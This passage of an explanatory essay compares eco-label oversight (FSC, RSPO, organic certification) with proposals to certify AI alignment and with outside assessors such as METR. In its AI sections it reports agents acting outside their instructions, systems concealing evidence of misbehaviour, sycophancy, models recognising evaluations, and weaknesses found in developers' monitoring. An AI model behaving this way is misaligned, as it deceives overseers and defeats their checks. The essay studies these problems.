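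Local subcontractors seem to be a common weak point. In March 2026 the British certifier Soil Association Certification announced that it had found fraud involving a subcontracted auditor in Türkiye. It dismissed the auditor and suspended its work in the country (*Certification update*, 2026). In Myanmar, ASI checked every FSC certifier for risks such as forced labour, and most certified companies there lost their certificates, at least temporarily. Still not satisfied, ASI decided in 2025 to remove the country from certifiers' accreditation or monitor more closely any that stayed (FSC, *Update on the implementation of the Core Labour Requirements in Myanmar*).

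But a suspension can be fairly mild. According to FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM TRADA*, ASI suspended the British certifier BM TRADA in February 2020 for not properly correcting a failure to spot a client's violations. BM TRADA couldn't take on new clients but had to keep auditing existing ones. The suspension lasted about seven months. In that time, a certifier that normally signs 100 new clients a year would sign about 58 fewer, but it could keep all its existing ones.

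ASI can also end an accreditation. It oversees certifiers for the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a label run by palm oil producers, buyers and campaign groups. At the end of 2015 it withdrew SGS Malaysia's accreditation, and neither ASI nor the RSPO would at first explain why. REDD-Monitor's *SGS Malaysia’s RSPO accredition was terminated because SGS Malaysia carried out audits* (2016) later reported that the reason was that SGS had kept auditing while suspended. Other certifiers can't learn much from a rival's punishment if they don't know what it did wrong.

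Scheme owners can also expel members. The RSPO once expelled 15 members for failing to submit annual reports three years in a row and suspended 62 others for missing two, according to Eco-Business' *Palm oil certification body purges membership*. A missing report is easy to prove, so these expulsions are weak evidence of how the RSPO treats members that mistreat workers.

Expelled producers may also come back. The FSC blocked a Chinese maker of bamboo plywood in 2022 for false claims. The company got certified again under another name, without telling its new certifier about its past, and went on making false claims. The FSC extended the block by a year and a half (FSC, 2024).

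It is hard to tell whether this oversight has made certifiers more careful. The FSC says ASI has found fewer major failures among them over the past decade, and regards this as a sign of improvement. But ASI changed its methods in the same period to concentrate on the riskiest cases, so it could also have found fewer failures because it looked in different places or less often.

### Checking the goods

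Suppose a sawmill buys enough certified logs to make 50 cubic metres of boards but sells 80 as certified. It shows its auditor invoices for 50, and its customers' auditors confirm that the mill has a valid certificate. Each audit looks fine, and only someone who adds up what all the customers bought will find the extra 30.

The FSC has had no central record that would allow this. Instead, ASI picks certain supply chains, asks every company for its figures and compares them. In Vietnam, it collected a year's data from holders of 56 forest certificates and 368 trading certificates, then investigated ten groups of companies more closely because of mismatches and other warning signs. Certifiers terminated six certificates because the holders didn't answer the request for data, according to FSC's *Final results of the Vietnam Forest Management investigation*.

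Checking whether traded volumes match can work for a single product. After finding mismatched volumes in paulownia, a light wood used in snowboards, the FSC blocked several companies and required proof of which forest the wood came from. A second check in 2022 found only one company making false claims. But a check can take one or two years, by which time customers have bought the goods, and it covers a very small share of the trade.

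The Sustainable Biomass Program, which certifies wood pellets and chips, makes every company record every sale. Wood that isn't in the system loses its certified status. Holst reports in *SBP proves supply-chain traceability doesn’t take a decade* that the program built this system in just over a year and now covers almost 400 certificate holders in 36 countries. The FSC has about 170 times as many chain-of-custody certificates, for everything from furniture to toilet paper, so the example shows that the method works but not that the FSC could have copied it in a year.

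As with organic grain, matching volumes can't reveal a producer who broke the rules on certified land.

Product tests can identify the species of a piece of wood and often roughly where it grew, which helps to detect Russian birch labelled as coming from elsewhere. But they can't distinguish certified from uncertified trees of the same species in the same country.

Unannounced factory audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, so the evidence for surprise visits is weaker than their popularity with regulators suggests. Surprise visits may work better when inspectors know what to look for. After outsiders alleged forced labour and unpaid wages on Malaysian palm oil plantations, investigators visited at short notice, and ASI then suspended two certifiers, according to RSPO's *ASI notice of suspension of noncompliant palm oil certification bodies* (2015).

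### Publishing audit reports

If certifiers had to publish their reports, a village beside a certified forest could read what the inspector wrote about it and object. A rival could check whether the acreage was plausible. Certifiers would also have to write for many more readers than their client and ASI.

Only 34% of the labels that Darnall and colleagues studied required public reports, making this the least common of the seven rules. In 2011, FSC members narrowly rejected a Greenpeace motion to publish full reports with the confidential parts removed. At the time, outsiders could see only part of the reports on forests and none of those on trading companies. Industry representatives worried about confidentiality, according to Preferred by Nature, although an executive of one timber company strongly supported the motion. Some members also objected to the motion's proposal to save companies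 money by no longer translating forest reports.

The case for publishing reports is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning, since none of these studies compares similar labels with and without public reports to see which have more honest producers. A certifier that fakes an audit can also publish a fake report, which will mislead readers unless one of them knows the place supposedly audited.

### What the safeguards cost

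Inspections cost small producers more per unit sold. Suppose a family cuts 150 cubic metres of timber a year and pays $3,000 for its audit, while a large company cuts 150,000 and pays $60,000. The family pays $20 a cubic metre and the company 40 cents. Adding surprise visits, tests and digital records widens the gap, unless the scheme owner makes exceptions. In 2017, FSC members passed a package of measures for small and community forests (Mongabay, *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose*, 2017). In 2025 they voted to help these forests find markets, which suggests the earlier measures hadn't solved the problem.

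Rules that need wide agreement also change slowly. The FSC last made major revisions to its chain-of-custody standards about ten years ago, and the next revision should take effect in July 2027. The dispute over logging in intact forests lasted ten years. If the tracing system arrives on time in 2030, it will come eight years after the economic chamber vetoed the earlier version.

Inviting public comment on a standard doesn't necessarily make it stricter. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) tracked 7,945 public comments on eight standards, for products from farmed trout to jewellery. In 92% of cases, the comment made no visible difference. Businesses and their allies wrote two thirds of the signed comments, but standard setters were no more likely to act on theirs than on other people's. Standard setters were more likely to act on requests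 for weaker rules than on requests for stronger ones, whoever made them.

That doesn't prove the standards got weaker overall. If a scheme owner starts with a very demanding draft, most changes will loosen it, but the final version can still be stricter than the old standard. Companies may also have influenced the draft before it opened for comment.

With a government standard, there is also the risk that one group can change what the label means for everyone by persuading the government. Hydroponic growers in the United States persuaded the government to let them use the "organic" label, though people dispute whether this was industry capture or a reasonable reading of the law.

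### Strict rules and easier entry

The FSC survived partly by making exceptions, even as it tightened other rules. According to Utrecht University, the dispute over intact forests threatened the FSC's existence until members agreed to allow some logging in these forests.

A label's survival is therefore poor evidence that it stayed strict. It is also poor evidence that its safeguards worked, because the comparison leaves out labels that had the same safeguards and failed. Guillery estimated that at least a fifth of the FSC's claims were false during his ten years, although the FSC had its chambers, accreditation body and campaigners throughout.

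The safeguards differ in how much they depend on shoppers. None requires shoppers to read a standard, but two become much less effective if shoppers stop paying attention. Retailers fear a scandal because of how their customers will react, and published reports have little effect on sales unless customers care what campaigners find in them.

Laws, accreditation and the FSC's chambers rely on smaller groups of people whose job is to pay attention. They can fail too, if officials are slow or the strict members leave, but they don't fail just because shoppers are busy. Matching volumes needs the least vigilance, because once every company has to enter its purchases and sales, a computer can find the missing 30 cubic metres, even if the people buying the boards have never heard of the FSC.

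## AI alignment as an attribute buyers cannot check

In 2018 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a certificate for artificial intelligence (AI) that drew partly on Fairtrade. Outside auditors would check AI developers and their lower-risk products against a standard for trustworthy AI. By 2021, when Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification, nobody had written the standard and Australia had not adopted the idea.

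The comparison with Fairtrade is most interesting for *alignment*, the property of an AI system of reliably pursuing what its developers and users intend, also when nobody is checking. An aligned system that runs a firm's accounts won't hide its mistakes or use passwords that nobody gave it, even if it could get away with doing so. The argument that alignment is like fair pay for coffee farmers has four steps:

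1. Customers learn how useful an AI system is by using it.
2. They can't see how it would act when nobody is checking, or in a rare situation where a lot is at stake.
3. The threat of losing customers therefore pushes developers to make their systems competent more than it pushes them to make them aligned.
4. Any developer can say that its system is safe, so buyers can't find the aligned systems by comparing claims.

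If this is right, usefulness is an experience attribute and alignment is a credence attribute, and a developer that spends money on alignment is like a coffee roaster who pays farmers properly while his rivals only print "fair" on the bag. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about "trustworthy" AI, which for them also includes fairness and benefit to users. They use Akerlof's used-car example to explain why a firm with safety teams and thorough testing can't charge more for its AI.

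### What customers find out by using AI

Customers learn a lot about how useful an AI system is. A programmer can run the code it writes and see whether it works. But someone who asks it for medical advice is more like a car owner at a garage, who can't tell whether the car needed the new part.

Users may also prefer misaligned behavior. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which raises satisfaction scores but makes the answers less reliable. Repeat purchases then reward a kind of misalignment. This is worse than the coffee case, where repeat purchases only fail to punish underpayment.

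Some AI misconduct does come to light, though, and more often than coffee drinkers have ever had news of underpaid farmers. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web and running programs. From late August 2026, a new case of agents acting outside their instructions emerged every week or two, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

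Large customers can also learn more about a system than small ones. Suppose a system does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of encountering the failure that year, while a firm that gives it a million should encounter it about ten times. The larger firm can also pay for its own tests before buying, much as a supermarket can read the standards behind a coffee label.

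But buyers can't learn from a million routine invoices what the system would do if it had a chance to copy itself to another company's computers. The count also leaves out any failures the system conceals. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, warned that such systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

Alignment is therefore a credence attribute for most customers and only partly one for the largest. It is less clear whether it is also a Potemkin attribute. Cihon and colleagues use that term for facts about how a developer built a system, such as how thoroughly it tested the system before release. They class safety against rare threats as a credence attribute in their looser sense, one that outsiders can detect after many observations. Alignment itself is a fact about the product. No test of a coffee bean can reveal what the farmer was paid,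 because the pay leaves no trace in it. But whatever makes an AI system misaligned is somewhere in the numbers that make up the system, and an inspector can have a complete copy of them. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether a system is aligned, though better science might one day let a laboratory test for it.

### Are claims of safety cheap?

Any company can say that its AI system is safe, and vague claims are hard to disprove, as with a detergent labelled "kind to nature". Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was giving her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or refute.

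Detailed honesty, by contrast, can hurt a developer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, potential plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while one that says little avoids this. Cleaner firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model stay silent for a similar reason, but here the developer is penalized for disclosure itself.

Investors don't seem much better than customers at telling developers apart. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

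Still, some signals are informative because companies sacrifice something to send them. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. Slowing down sets a company back against its rivals. Outsiders can't easily check how much a company slowed or why, so these reports are better evidence than a slogan but weaker than a measurement. Anthropic has also made a sacrifice by letting an outsider publish an unflattering review.

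### Inspecting without an agreed test

The organic standard forbids synthetic fertiliser, so a farm inspector knows to look for receipts for it. She may miss a receipt, but if she found one, she and the farmer would agree that it showed a violation.

Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a system aligned or only taught it to do well on the tests.

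In a few cases, developers can prove that a system behaves well. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using an automated investment adviser. An engineer writes a requirement as a logical formula, such as "if the customer is averse to risk, the portfolio is low-risk". A program then checks mathematically whether the formula holds for every possible customer and, if it doesn't, finds one for whom it fails. An ordinary test covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. But the method works only for requirements that can be written as formulas, and nobody knows how to write "does what its users intend" as one.

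In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that certificates for AI agents should state only what the certifier can feasibly know. A certificate might specify which tools an agent can use, how much its user has authorised it to do without asking, or how it deletes sensitive information. It probably couldn't give a useful upper limit on the chance that the agent will ever break a safety rule, and one that appeared to would give people a false sense of security.

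That is sensible advice, but customers may read more into such a certificate than it covers. Most Americans in the 2014 survey thought "organic" meant free of artificial ingredients, and a business that sees "certified agent" on a website may well think it means "safe agent".

A certifier can also check the developer's procedures, for example whether it tests its systems, keeps records and investigates accidents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, takes this approach. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that a company can meet all the standard's requirements with a product that does its users no measurable good. Cihon and colleagues call this *means-ends decoupling*, in which a company follows the rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose. They distinguish it from *symbol-substance decoupling*, in which a company is certified but doesn't follow the rules.

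Buyers and cooperatives in Costa Rica's coffee trade followed the Fairtrade rules, but pickers gained nothing detectable. Researchers could discover this by looking at pickers' incomes. If AI developers followed alignment procedures that didn't work, researchers would have no equivalent figure to check.

### A product that can recognise the inspection

An AI system may be able to tell that someone is testing it, whereas grain doesn't change when an inspector arrives. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

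Suppose that one AI model in ten is misaligned, and that a test gives each model an opportunity to misbehave. Aligned models never take it. Misaligned models take it 80% of the time unless they recognise the test, in which case they never do. The table shows the probability that a model that passes the test is misaligned.

| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
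|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.2% |
| Half the time | 60% | 6.3% |
| 96% of the time | 96.8% | 9.7% |

In the last row, passing the test reduces the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.7%, so the certifier learns almost nothing.

The institute's figure alone isn't enough to put Mythos 5.2 in that row, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so in 96% of real tasks as well, it couldn't tell the two apart, and a misaligned model that was careful during tests would have to be careful nearly all the time. A certifier therefore wants tests that look like ordinary work, which is harder than making an unannounced inspection.

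Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The formula for deterring fraud, *G* > *p* × *L*, assumes that the cheat knows he is cheating. A farmer knows whether he sprayed, so the threat of prison can deter him. A developer may sincerely but wrongly believe its system is aligned, and then no penalty for lying would help. Liability for the harm itself would still give the developer a reason to check more carefully.

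Instead of testing a system, one can watch what it does in real use, much as matching volumes of timber replaces a visit to the sawmill. Developers already monitor the agents that work inside their companies. But METR staff found new vulnerabilities when they spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and again when they spent three weeks on OpenAI's in October with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Unlike timber, an agent with access to a company's computers may also be able to alter the records of what it did.

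AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because copies of a model are identical. A farm scheme has to visit every farm, but one good evaluation of a model could cover millions of users. It may not cover all of them, because, as Chan and colleagues explain, the same model can behave differently with different tools, instructions and history. If users modify agents themselves, other people learn little about those agents from the developer's certification. Developers also replace their models often, so even a good certificate would soon refer to an old product.

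Cihon and colleagues also warn that if an AI system became more capable than people in many fields, people might be unable to correct any fault an inspection revealed. Certification would then have to take place while the developer was still building the system.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

Customers might not pay enough for alignment even if they had perfect information about it. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the firm using the system would bear 5% of the damage, it would pay only $500 a year to remove the risk, unless it also cared about the other victims.

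The damage can fall on others. In August 2026 METR published its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The larger dangers that worry Cotra, such as AI systems overthrowing governments, would affect people who have never paid for AI.

Organic food and Fairtrade coffee also promise benefits to strangers, and some shoppers pay for them. But people buy Fairtrade coffee partly because they think about the farmer, while a company choosing software for its accounts department probably gives much less thought to bystanders. A voluntary AI label would have to rely on customers' concern for other people, unless the law made developers or users pay for the harm.

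### A market with few sellers

Some of the problems with eco-labels are smaller for AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, while there are thousands of organic farms. These companies are famous enough that customers can tell them apart without a logo. Customers can also connect a scandal to the company responsible, whereas shoppers could not tell which chicken had been fed Randy Constant's corn.

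Having so few clients makes the certifier's position harder, however. A certifier with 2,000 farms loses very little income when one leaves, but a certifier with four clients that pay equal fees loses a quarter of its income. *F*, the profit it risks by being strict, is therefore large compared with its whole business. Even if its fees came from somewhere else, it would still need the developers' permission to see anything important.

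Secrecy is also a bigger problem in certifying AI than in certifying farms. A farmer can let a rival read his inspection report without losing much, but details of how one company trains its AI could help another catch up. Developers may therefore be least willing to publish the evidence that best supports a certifier's conclusion.

### What labels do to people's trust in AI

In an early study of AI labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI worked.

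Later results are more mixed. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest it. One group had an automated adviser with no further information, and another had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third group's automated adviser had a mathematical proof that it took account of customers' preferences. The rest had a certified human adviser. Certification and proof made almost no difference to how much people trusted the adviser. People seemed to give somewhat more money to the adviser with the proof, but the difference was not clear enough to rely on.

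The researchers then told participants whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their ratings of the adviser substantially. One investment is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, since even a good adviser sometimes loses money, but customers are used to this kind of evidence. The result fits the argument that customers reward what they see in use. It also suggests that they wouldn't give a developer much more credit for a strong proof than for an ordinary certificate.

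*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found no clear effect of wording on at least one question, which was whether AI in cars refrains from abusing its advantages over users. People who saw the word "trustworthy" had about 20% higher odds of giving a more favourable answer, but the data are consistent with anything from 13% lower odds to 67% higher.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, cite an experiment that found no evidence that AI labels increase trust. One possible explanation is that a label helps only while people are undecided, and adds nothing once they trust a system or have rejected it. In their own study, Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels modelled on the EU's energy label, which reported a model's accuracy and energy use. The interviewees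 liked the labels, and one called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Their trust depended a good deal on who vouched for the labels, and they disagreed about whether that should be the developer or a third party.

None of these studies tested that last condition. Buyers will pay *q* × *v*, and the experiments measure how a label changes *q*, the buyer's belief, but not whether that belief is correct.

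### The privacy seal that meant little

TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, sold websites a seal meant to show that it had checked their privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite research that found it often had not checked anything, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that found websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

A seal can end up on the worst sites if it is easy to get. A well-known shop gains little from one because customers already trust it, while an obscure site that plans to sell its visitors' data gains a lot. Suppose there are 100 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones, and 20 of the honest and 40 of the dishonest buy the seal. Two thirds of the sites with the seal are then dishonest, compared with 43% of those without it, so a visitor would do better to avoid the seal.

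Dishonest sites would fail a strict certification test. If certifiers of AI systems can't reliably detect misalignment, they may struggle to run such a test even if they try. The developer with the most doubtful system would then have the most to gain from a certificate, and could still get one. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing the certifiers and making them disclose how they work.

### The case for certifying anyway

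Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten ways of governing AI, including laws, voluntary standards and labels. None required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. Six gave buyers no usable signal of quality, three gave a partial one, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gave a strong one.

One proposal is for an independent body to certify AI systems in use, not just models before release. The certificate would have several levels, as LEED does for buildings. A company could get the lowest level with evidence that responsible developers already collect, but would need stronger proof of benefit to reach the higher ones.

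Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that nobody can measure enough to make certification work. They reply that the leading developers already have test results, monitoring records and accident reports, so certifiers would mainly need to put these in a standard form and check them. This is a good answer for an AI system that sorts job applications, because an auditor can compare its decisions with what happened to the applicants, but a weak one for alignment. They say themselves that the most capable systems increasingly notice tests and adjust their behaviour, which makes the test results unreliable even in a standard form.

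The second objection is that governments should handle this by law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law should set the minimum, but think certification can start while legislators are still catching up. American organic food was certified privately long before the federal law, which supports their view on timing. But Congress then had to replace the private standards, which is less reassuring about the result.

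The third objection, which they consider the most practical, is that buyers may not care. They reply that certificates should become part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Their example is SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how companies protect customers' data. No law requires it, but suppliers had to comply once large business customers started demanding it.

Large retailers did something similar for timber labels, so this could well get developers to seek certificates. How good those certificates are depends on why the customer wants them. A bank that could lose millions through a misaligned agent has reason to care how good the audit is, while a purchasing department that only needs a document for its files will accept the cheapest certificate.

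### METR inside Anthropic

Nobody yet issues a widely accepted certificate of alignment, but outside assessors have started to examine the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person team from METR roughly the access its own staff have. The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

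Anthropic presents independent evaluation as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. The company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives METR more access and more freedom to publish than its other evaluators.

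METR took no payment from Anthropic for the first large assessment, only free use of Anthropic's AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It can afford this because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In this respect, METR is closer to the Gujarat auditors paid from the researchers' central pool than to those paid by the factories. But Anthropic chose its assessor, whereas the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random.

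Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customers' data or Anthropic's own model designs. Сизов reports that METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

The first assessment came out on 5 November under broader terms, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most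 informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing.

On 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to ask Anthropic about the removed evidence. Anthropic refused to supply it. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads its British and Irish business, said that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

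Nobody outside Anthropic can re-check METR's most important evidence, whereas engineers could re-check the auditors' readings in Gujarat. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly to let other scientists judge which evaluators are competent and to stop companies from getting away with hiring overly friendly ones. Anthropic's removals limit how far METR can meet that standard.

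Critics think METR is too close to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that METR has too few people and that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Banks can't do this to their supervisors, although Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision.

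METR's published reviews, however, don't look like the work of a captured assessor. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. In November, METR reviewed a later report and agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

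Gyges's stronger point is that METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing or selling a model. By contrast, an FSC certifier can withdraw a sawmill's certificate, after which the mill can't sell its boards as certified. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access to do its work, and the prospect of losing that access could still make it cautious.

### Four other arrangements

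In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on topics agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). As at Anthropic, the assessors can put pressure on the company mainly by publishing a critical report.

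Using four assessors may make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a problem, because all four would have to miss it or keep quiet. But OpenAI could also give the next sensitive topic to whichever assessor had been easiest to deal with. Accreditation bodies license the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but nobody accredits assessors like METR, so nobody can suspend one for being lenient. At present, a company's choice of assessor is limited mostly because few organisations have the necessary skills, as METR's appearance on both companies' lists suggests.

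The third arrangement comes from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These dates put into practice the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.)

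The companies hire their own auditors, so they can choose and replace them, much as American organic farmers choose certifiers. They also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. A company can't shop for a lenient interpretation of a standard that nobody knows yet, but its auditor could later influence how the company interprets it. Auditors do at least know how to check internal controls, such as whether two people must approve a model's release, even if they can't check whether the model is aligned.

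Connecticut has gone further towards certification. In June 2026 its governor signed HB 5222, which creates a pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations". These will assess whether AI systems meet state-defined safety and governance objectives, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. Unlike in the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, a public authority decides what the assessors look for. American organic food also has a public standard, but letting farmers choose and pay their certifiers still weakened the inspections. The same could happen in Connecticut if developers can choose among several verification organisations that all give the same approval.

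Developers can't choose who assesses them for the AI Safety Index, or opt out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the main companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. The companies aren't the institute's clients, it needs nobody's approval to publish, and its letter grades are easier to compare than METR's long reports. But the panel has to work from public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. METR's staff, by contrast, could read Anthropic's internal data, but had to leave most of the best evidence out of their report.
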